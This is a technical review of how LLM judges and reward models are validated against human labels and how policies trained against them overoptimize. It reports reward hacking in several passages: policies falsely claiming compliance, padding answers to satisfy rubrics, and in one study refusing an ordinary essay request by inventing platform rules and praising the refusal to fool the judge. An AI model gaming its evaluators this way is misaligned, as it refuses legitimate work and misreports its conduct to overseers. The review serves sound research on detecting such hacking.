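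Under a three-sentence limit, a binary checklist gives "no" to both a four-sentence answer and a forty-sentence one, although most people would mind the second far more. One response is to allow a third label. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges with human-style labels of "yes", "partial" and "no" for each constraint. *IF-RewardBench* avoids such cases by removing pairs in which both answers break a constraint but one breaks it less badly. A policy in training will produce many such pairs, and a critic that gives both answers the same verdict provides no training signal in favor of the smaller mistake.

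## Measuring how well a critic matches people

Developers usually measure how often a critic matches held-out human labels and compare this with how often two people give the same label, whether the critic judges whole answers or single requirements. InstructGPT's reward model matched its annotators' choices 72.4% of the time, and the annotators matched one another 72.6% of the time. A critic that always gives the majority's answer can match people more often than they match each other, so these figures don't show that the reward model had learned all it could from the labels.

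### The highest score a critic can reach

The agreement rate between annotators sets a range for the best score a critic could get. Take one pair of answers, and let $p$ be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular answer. Two annotators picked at random both choose it with probability $p^2$, and both choose the other with probability $(1-p)^2$. A critic can do no better than choose the more popular answer, which matches a random annotator with probability $p$. If $m = 2p - 1$ is the majority's lead, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice, then

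$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+m^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = \frac{1+m}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% across all pairs means that $m^2$ averages 0.452. The best possible accuracy depends on the average of $m$ instead, and many mixtures of easy and contested pairs have the same average $m^2$. Because $m$ lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than $m^2$, so its average is at least 0.452. Its average also can't exceed the square root of 0.452, which is 0.672. For an agreement rate $A$, the ceiling $C$ therefore satisfies

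$$A \le C \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For InstructGPT, this puts the ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if the majority was the same size in every pair. The reward model's 72.4% could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 11.2 points below the ceiling.

Three labels per pair wouldn't show whether people disagree equally often on every pair or only on pairs where they are evenly split, because the agreement rate already determines how often all three labels would match. Five labels would help. If every pair had the same 83.6% majority, about 19% of pairs would produce a three-to-two vote, compared with 34% if all the disagreement came from pairs where people are evenly split.

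The derivation assumes that annotators label independently, that the critic doesn't know who labelled each pair, and that there are no ties. InstructGPT's annotators could record ties, which OpenAI left out when training the reward model, so the two percentages may not cover the same comparisons. The agreement rate also has a margin of error of 1.5 points. That alone means the top of the range could be anywhere from 82.5% to 84.7%.

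The ceiling also changes if the reference label is a majority vote. With three votes per pair, a perfect critic would match the label 93% of the time with equal majorities, but only 72.6% of the time with even splits. One critic's accuracy against majority votes therefore can't be compared with another's accuracy against single labels.

### Scores on contested and uncontested items

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) collected five labels per item, enough to see how a judge's score changes with human agreement. For its dataset, UPHELD, professional script writers wrote conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. Language models then wrote alternatives to individual turns. For each alternative, five annotators compared its content and style with the writer's version and said whether it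 was a reasonable reply. The average kappa between annotators was only 0.33.

The researchers grouped items by how many annotators gave the most common score, then measured how often an AI judge gave that score too.

| Annotators giving the most common score | Judge grading from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
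| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

All five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. The judge looks reliable on those items but much weaker on the rest, and an overall average would hide that difference. Developers could also raise the score without improving the judge by removing contested items. HelpSteer3-Preference removed such items when it filtered its labels.

Some of the difference may come from the items rather than from noise in their labels. Annotators agreed most about two kinds of control item, a random reply and a reworded copy of the writer's turn, and both should be easy for a judge. The table doesn't separate these from ordinary replies on which all five annotators agreed.

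UPHELD also shows that a model can match human ratings well on one dataset and poorly on another. Subasic and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical model, to predict human ratings from a combination of automatic scores. Its predictions correlated at 0.63 with people's content ratings on held-out UPHELD items, but at only 0.23 on chatbot conversations from another source, which annotators had rated under the same instructions.

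### What small validation studies can support

Researchers who use an AI judge often label a small sample themselves and report that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a test of whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to have feelings or otherwise encourage unhealthy attachment. Six annotators worked in pairs to label 90 replies. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

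With 90 replies, the human agreement rate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the study could rule out a very poor judge but not a gap of several points. A second study by the same team, with 180 replies, found a somewhat larger gap. People agreed with each other 86.7% of the time, with Claude 82.2%, and with GPT-5.4 only 71.7%.

The second study also measured agreement on each of the nine rules separately. For invented personal details, Claude matched people 97.5% of the time. For flattery, two people agreed on 90% of replies, but the three judges tested matched them only 65% to 70% of the time. With only 20 replies per rule, the true human agreement on flattery could plausibly be as low as 70%. Still, all three judges scored below the measured human agreement on flattery, and a developer who wanted to reduce flattery could not see this from the overall kappa.

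Some of the agreement also came from how the study was done. Huang and colleagues had revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and the annotators came from their research group. Other people, or another model, might reasonably read the same rules differently.

A judge can appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B labelled how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. Its kappa with one expert was 0.67 on 320 replies. A second expert labelled 100 of these, and the kappa between the two experts was 0.58.

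One question was whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge matched the first expert on 70.9% of all 320 replies, but the 100 replies that both experts labelled seem to have been harder for it. The experts agreed on 69 of those 100, and the judge matched their shared label on only 31 of the 69 (44.9%). Even if it had also matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts disagreed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100. The judge mostly had trouble telling degrees of revision apart. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four options into two, it matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time.

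The comparison also depends on how people reached their labels. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether 43 suggestions for improving websites were useful. When they worked alone, their agreement was 0.38, measured by kappa. They then debated the suggestions and changed nine labels, which raised kappa to 0.72.

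GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Chowdhury and colleagues describe these as 67% and 82% of human agreement, using the annotators' agreement after debate as the ceiling. Compared with the annotators' agreement before debate, both models would have appeared to outperform people. Neither comparison is quite fair, because debate makes annotators agree more, partly because they hear each other's reasons, and a majority vote is easier to match than one person's first opinion.

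### Benchmarks that avoid contested preferences

LLMBar instead tests critics on answers whose quality isn't a matter of taste. It does this by having a model answer a slightly altered version of an instruction, a method Self-Taught Evaluators also uses to create training pairs.

JudgeBench tests whether critics can tell correct answers from incorrect ones on difficult mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), GPT-4o and the best reward models scored only about 64%, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have since become far better at these subjects, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the best judges perform now.

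*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on several kinds of checkable quality, using 1,865 prompts. In five of its six categories, a critic must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users. This reduces the chance that a critic saw them in training, or that developers had already used them to test the policies the critic would train.

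The method of finding the good answer varies by category:

- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks which answer complies.
- In mathematics, the team took the most common answer among several models as correct, then checked every item by hand.
- For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree that an answer was accurate or inaccurate, and people checked only some of the results.
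- The "focus" category uses LLMBar's method of answering an altered request.

The remaining categories are safety and "ties". Ties are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A critic should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. Ordinary comparison data doesn't test this, because each comparison has only one winner.

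| Critic | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Factual accuracy | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 |

In these 2025 results, precise instructions were the hardest category for all three critics. However, a score of 66.3% is better here than it would be on pairs, because the critic has to rank the right answer above three others. A critic that had an independent 87% chance of getting each of those three comparisons right would succeed on about 66% of prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2's near-perfect score on focus shows that noticing an answer to the wrong question is much easier than noticing a broken rule.

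Malik and colleagues found that leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench. The original is now close to saturation, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* notes that it favours critics trained on GPT-4's preferences. Scores on the two tests were also less closely related for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself. The team sees this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the original test.

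Removing contested preferences also removes many of the judgements that developers need a critic to make. In the precise-instructions category, the team confirmed that following the instruction hadn't made the good answer worse in other ways. This category, like IF-RewardBench, therefore doesn't test how a critic weighs one fault against another.

### Whether a more accurate critic trains a better policy

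Developers mainly want to know which critic will lead to the best answers. In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the critic scores highest. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests other than RewardBench 2, and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did on the seven tests.

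With PPO training, the relationship between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker. The team trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality. These policies did about as well as a version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 across the tests, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy.

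Some of the best-scoring reward models barely helped. All of them had been trained from a different starting model than the policy. In one case, the reward model and policy shared a base model, but the reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tülu 3. Training the reward model on prompts very different from those used in PPO also hurt. The team therefore recommends applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy, instead of using that reward model directly.

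An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found an even less favourable result for the original RewardBench. Among the best reward models, higher scores correlated with worse policies after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a critic ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose one critic gives three answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Their accuracy is identical, but the second critic gives the policy hardly any reason to change. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores that a critic $r$ gives to the answers a policy $\pi$ is likely to write:

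$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The paper proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the average variance of the critic's scores raised to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds no matter how accurate the critic is. Because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, a critic that works well for training one policy can be nearly useless for another.

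They tested this on a small policy, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people. They trained five critics on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many training pairs came from the policy's own answers. They also made a sixth critic by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

| Critic | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
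|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate critic with compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate critics. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the trained critics worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM's scores were the measure of success. After one pass, the policy's improvement correlated at 0.83 with the critic's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with its accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

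Those correlations rest on only six critics, one of which was built to be accurate but uninformative. The researchers note that accuracy isn't usually harmful, and that an inaccurate critic with widely spread scores eventually pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The training method could also matter. GRPO divides each score by the spread within its group, which should cancel any compression that affects every answer to a prompt equally, but the main experiments used RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less computation.

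The last two columns of the table may be more important in practice. The critic trained with no pairs from the policy would rank far above the one trained only on such pairs in a held-out test on other models' answers, but it ranks below that critic on the policy's own answers. Human labels on a few hundred of the current policy's answers could therefore be more useful for choosing a critic than a large public benchmark.

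### Correcting a judge's average with a few human labels

Judges that rank models in the same order can still disagree about how often an answer is bad. When Huang and colleagues had three judges assess the same replies, the judges ranked the chatbots almost identically. But Claude Opus 4.6 marked Claude Opus 5.5 as breaking a rule in 28.5% of checks, while GPT-5.4 did so in 41.2%. A developer who needs the true rate has to determine how far each judge's rate is from the rate people would report.

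One option is to change the judge's instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the suggestions people had rejected, so they added a sentence telling it to be conservative. This raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, but the increase doesn't show how much bias remained.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, leaves the judge as it is and uses a small set of human labels to measure and subtract its average error. If the judge gives verdicts $f(x_i)$ on $N$ answers, and people give labels $y_j$ to a random sample of $n$ answers, the estimate is

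$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

where a verdict is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

Suppose a judge passes 71% of 10,000 answers, and annotators label a random 400 of them. Among those 400, the judge passed 48 answers that the annotators failed and failed 16 that they passed. The judge's pass rate was therefore too high by 32 answers in 400, or eight percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 63%. Its margin of error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.7 points from the 400 human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 580 human labels.

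The benefit depends on how often the judge is wrong about individual answers, because a constant bias is easy to subtract. In this example, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 16% of answers. If they had disagreed on 5%, with the same corrected pass rate, the margin would have been about 2.4 points, the same as with nearly 1,600 human labels. If they had disagreed on 30%, with mistakes equally common in both directions, the correction would have added more uncertainty than the judge removed.

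A refinement avoids this by multiplying the judge's verdicts in both parts of the formula by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower for less reliable judges. If people and the judge each pass half of all answers, the best weight equals kappa, and for a large $N$ the estimate is as precise as one from $1/(1-\kappa^2)$ times as many human labels without a judge. With a kappa of 0.45, about the level for InstructGPT's annotators, 400 human labels would give the precision of roughly 500. With a kappa of 0.9, they would give the precision of about 2,100.

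People must label a random sample of the answers that the developer wants to measure. Comparing two policies requires human labels for some answers from each. A judge that favours length will overrate a wordy policy more than a terse one, so subtracting the same correction from both would not remove the wordy policy's unfair advantage.

The method also corrects only the average score. It can show that a judge is eight points too generous overall, but not which answers the judge should have failed. During reinforcement learning, the policy would still receive the judge's uncorrected score for each answer, and subtracting eight points from every score wouldn't change which answers the policy learned to prefer.

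## What happens when a model is trained against a critic

A critic can agree well with people on a fixed set of answers and still steer a policy trained against it toward worse ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters that agreed with annotators nearly as often as annotators agreed with one another (66.9%). The researchers also trained policies to different degrees against a reward model and had people judge the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

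Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the critic overrates them. Suppose a critic is accurate except that it overrates answers that include a statement that every instruction was followed, and one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers includes one. This error would hardly change the critic's accuracy on a random test set. But a developer who sampled 1,000 answers to a prompt would have a 63% chance of getting at least one with such a statement, and the critic might well rank it first. With enough reinforcement learning, almost every answer could include one.

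### How a KL penalty limits the change

The penalty in InstructGPT's training objective is meant to prevent this. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence measures how much more likely the trained policy is to write its answers than the starting model was, and it is zero if the two behave identically. A policy that wrote only answers the starting model produces one time in 1,000 would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9.

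With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty for that much change is only 0.14 points of reward. If the critic overrated these answers by half a point and scored all others equally, a fully trained policy would write them almost every time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, they would make up about 13% of its answers, and with $\beta$ at 0.2, about 1%.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) explains that the penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the critic is right, so it would hold those answers back just as much if they really were half a point better. Developers therefore have to compromise on its strength. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that too strong a penalty makes the policy mimic the starting model, while too weak a penalty can lead to reward hacking.

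### Measuring the rise and fall in quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move before its answers get worse. Because this would have taken too many human labels, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy's answers against each of these smaller critics, usually without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

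They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the critic's favourite of $n$ answers. Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the answers it selects have a KL divergence from ordinary ones of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the improvement in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

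Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty's $\beta$) reflects how quickly the critic's mistakes undo the improvement. Both depend on the critic and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the improvement is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25:

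| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Sampling 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible improvement. Halving $\beta$ would double the maximum improvement and move the peak from 147 answers to about 24 million, so answers can be optimised much further against a critic with fewer exploitable mistakes before their quality falls.

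Random mistakes alone would not produce this decline. If a critic's score were an answer's true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in the score would be real, so the policy would keep improving, but more slowly than its scores. Gao and colleagues therefore think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the critic learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the critic may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

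A riddle from the paper shows why the gold score is a poor substitute for human judgement. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the small critic ranked "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest, scoring it 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, its top choice was an answer about a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, although few people would consider it a better answer. The gold judge makes mistakes too, and since it was also a GPT-3 reward model, the small critics may have shared some of them. The experiment could therefore understate how soon people would notice a decline.

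### Larger critics and more labels

Larger critics reached higher gold scores. With PPO, $\alpha$ stayed about the same as the critic grew, while $\beta$ fell. More comparisons also helped, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

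A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the answers at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn this result may depend on their training settings.

They did not find a clear formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in which the best achievable improvement grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained critics on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. If the formula is right, increasing $M$ from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the gain of increasing it from 600 to 300,000. The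 KL divergence a developer allows should also grow only with $\log M$.

The formula fitted far better than one in which the improvement grows in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest critic, however, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy.

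### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons might detect tricks that a reward model misses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this by fine-tuning judges to imitate scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that served as the gold judge. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then used each judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha) before policy training.

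| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without seeing the gold judge's | 0.860 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | Kept rising |

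The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that failed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. None of the four KL penalties tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented it either.

The policies in the last two rows gave bad answers despite their high scores. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B refused. It claimed that the platform's rules banned such essays, invented the text of those rules, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this answer 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy in all of them. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about this strategy, without success.

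The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the policy's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. It preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 89.6% of creative writing comparisons, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's. Reasoning judges resisted the exploits that worked on simpler judges, but this trick fooled them. The small judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so they probably learned its weaknesses too. Both fooled models date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to deceive.

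Milder claims of compliance have appeared in ordinary instruction-following training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the policy He and colleagues trained with rubrics for *AdvancedIF* got undeserved reward from its critic by adding long evaluations of its own answers. For the question about the sea, such a policy might end with a claim that the answer has three sentences, whether or not it does.

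### When a rubric rewards longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues studied rubric rewards in medicine and science by training the same policy against a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reference models. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria that the training critic had just begun to mark as met but all three reference models rejected. The last two rows of the table show the change in quality on a seven-point scale when models compared whole answers without a rubric.

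| Measure | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| Newly credited criteria rejected by all three models, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| The same, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the last checkpoint |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

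The increase in the share of rejected criteria is stronger evidence of exploitation than the percentages themselves. Any unreliable critic will sometimes give inconsistent verdicts, so its newly credited criteria will include many ordinary mistakes. But with the weak critic, the share kept growing, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase.

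The critics made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or made a related but different claim. For example, if a criterion required an answer to say both that rivers carry salt to the sea and that evaporation leaves it there, a critic might accept an answer that mentioned only the rivers.

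A better critic could not fix flaws in the rubrics. After training against the strong critic in medicine, models using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same models without rubrics preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On the seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate. They were also much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

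About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore score well by adding material. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion for telling users to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding a stock disclaimer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the exploits that researchers have seen with rubrics.

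Mahmoud and colleagues checked the reference models against medical and science experts on individual criteria, and found that the models agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. They did not ask people which whole answers they preferred, so people might object less to the extra length. In Lee and colleagues' study of AI feedback, length accounted for some of people's preference for the trained policies' summaries. Critics may reflect a real human preference for longer answers, which training then takes too far.

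### Fresh labels and ensembles

Retraining the critic on the policy's current answers should correct some of the mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit. The 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences already describes collecting new human labels during training. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new critic for each:

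$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the added improvement from $k$ rounds is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds and found that over-optimisation decreased, but improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was most reliable, though it limited how much the policy could change. This experiment also used a gold reward model, so it doesn't show how many rounds would be worthwhile with human annotators.

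An ensemble combines the scores of several critics, for instance by taking the lowest. With that rule, if three critics gave a padded answer 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the policy would receive −0.5 rather than the average of 1.1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles help. In another 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

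An ensemble of critics offers little protection when its members make the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues' two critics had nearly the same mix of error types, and both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 misjudged the fake refusals. Critics from different developers might be more independent, but an overly strict one could hold back good answers by giving them low scores.

Two recent methods change the rubric instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising the same list. It also checks how much the policy has improved on the training reward, because a method that merely slows training can appear to reduce exploitation. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

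### Stopping early and checking length or constraints separately

Stopping training at the right time would avoid much of the damage, but the critic's score rarely shows when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak critic, its score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the reference models' scores had peaked. Human checks could be a better guide. If people compared 400 pairs of answers from two checkpoints, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a clear decline but not a slight early one.

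Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' rubric score. With the strong critic, both kept improving until near the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original policy. The signal can show when a policy has stopped improving on the rubric, but not when training toward the rubric is making its answers worse.

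Developers can also adjust scores for length and formatting. Arena-Hard's adjustment lowered one model's creative writing score from 35.3% to 4.2%. But when Liu and colleagues trained another deceptive policy with a judge that compares pairs of answers, the adjustment only lowered its score on difficult prompts from 97.2% to 86.2%. It still ranked second, just behind OpenAI's o3. These adjustments changed only the evaluation scores, so they don't show what would happen if a developer penalised length during training. A fixed penalty could make the policy too brief when a question needs a long answer.

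An answer's false claims are much less likely to affect the result when code can check the constraint. A program that counts sentences will return the same number whether or not the answer claims to have three. Programs can also test whether a policy has really improved, and Wen and colleagues used Multi-IF to do this for the policies they trained against IF-Critic. But a policy can still exploit the exact wording of a rule, and it can satisfy every programmed check while giving a false explanation.

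## When the human labels are wrong or people cannot judge

Most tests of critics count a critic as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label. But the annotator may have made a mistake, or both judgments may be defensible. Developers need to know which, because retraining a critic to match mistaken labels makes it worse.

### Why a critic and an annotator disagree

Suppose an annotator and a critic compare two answers about the sea, and answer A contains a false claim about fish. If the annotator prefers answer B but the critic misses the false claim and prefers A, the critic is wrong. If the annotator believes the claim and chooses A while the critic chooses B, the annotator is wrong. Now suppose someone replaces A's explanation with one that is true but dull. One judge might prefer A for following every rule about form, and another might prefer B for holding a child's attention, without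 either making a mistake.

An agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose every pair has one right answer, which the annotator picks with probability $a$ and the critic with probability $c$, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

Swapping the annotator's accuracy $a$ and the critic's accuracy $c$ doesn't change how often they agree. If their mistakes are independent, an annotator who is right 90% of the time and a critic that is right 80% of the time agree on 74% of pairs, and so do an annotator at 80% and a critic at 90%. The agreement score is even more misleading when the critic shares the annotators' mistakes. If annotators are right about 80% of pairs, a critic that copies all their labels, including the wrong ones, scores 100%, while a critic that makes no mistakes scores 80%.

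When a critic and an annotator disagree on a pair, a developer can use blind adjudication, in which a new judge decides without knowing which verdict came from the critic. Otherwise, the judge might defer to the annotator or be persuaded by the critic's written reasons. When OpenAI used CriticGPT to recheck answers rated "flawless", the reviewers could see its critiques, so this check was not blind. The judge should also see some pairs on which the critic and annotator agreed, since both may be wrong. If several judges have the same facts and still disagree, both views are probably defensible.

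Adjudication doesn't help if the new judge shares the annotator's misconception. Factual disputes need an expert with enough time and access to sources, or test items whose answers the developer already knows, such as code with an inserted bug.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that grades whether answers inappropriately agree with users. Five experts produced adjudicated labels for 99 examples, and the grader matched 92.9% of them. The seven mismatches are more likely to be the grader's mistakes than if one hurried crowdworker had provided each label, although people might reasonably disagree about some of them.

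### Confident wording hides factual mistakes

Many annotators can make the same mistake for the same reason, and a critic trained on their labels can learn it.

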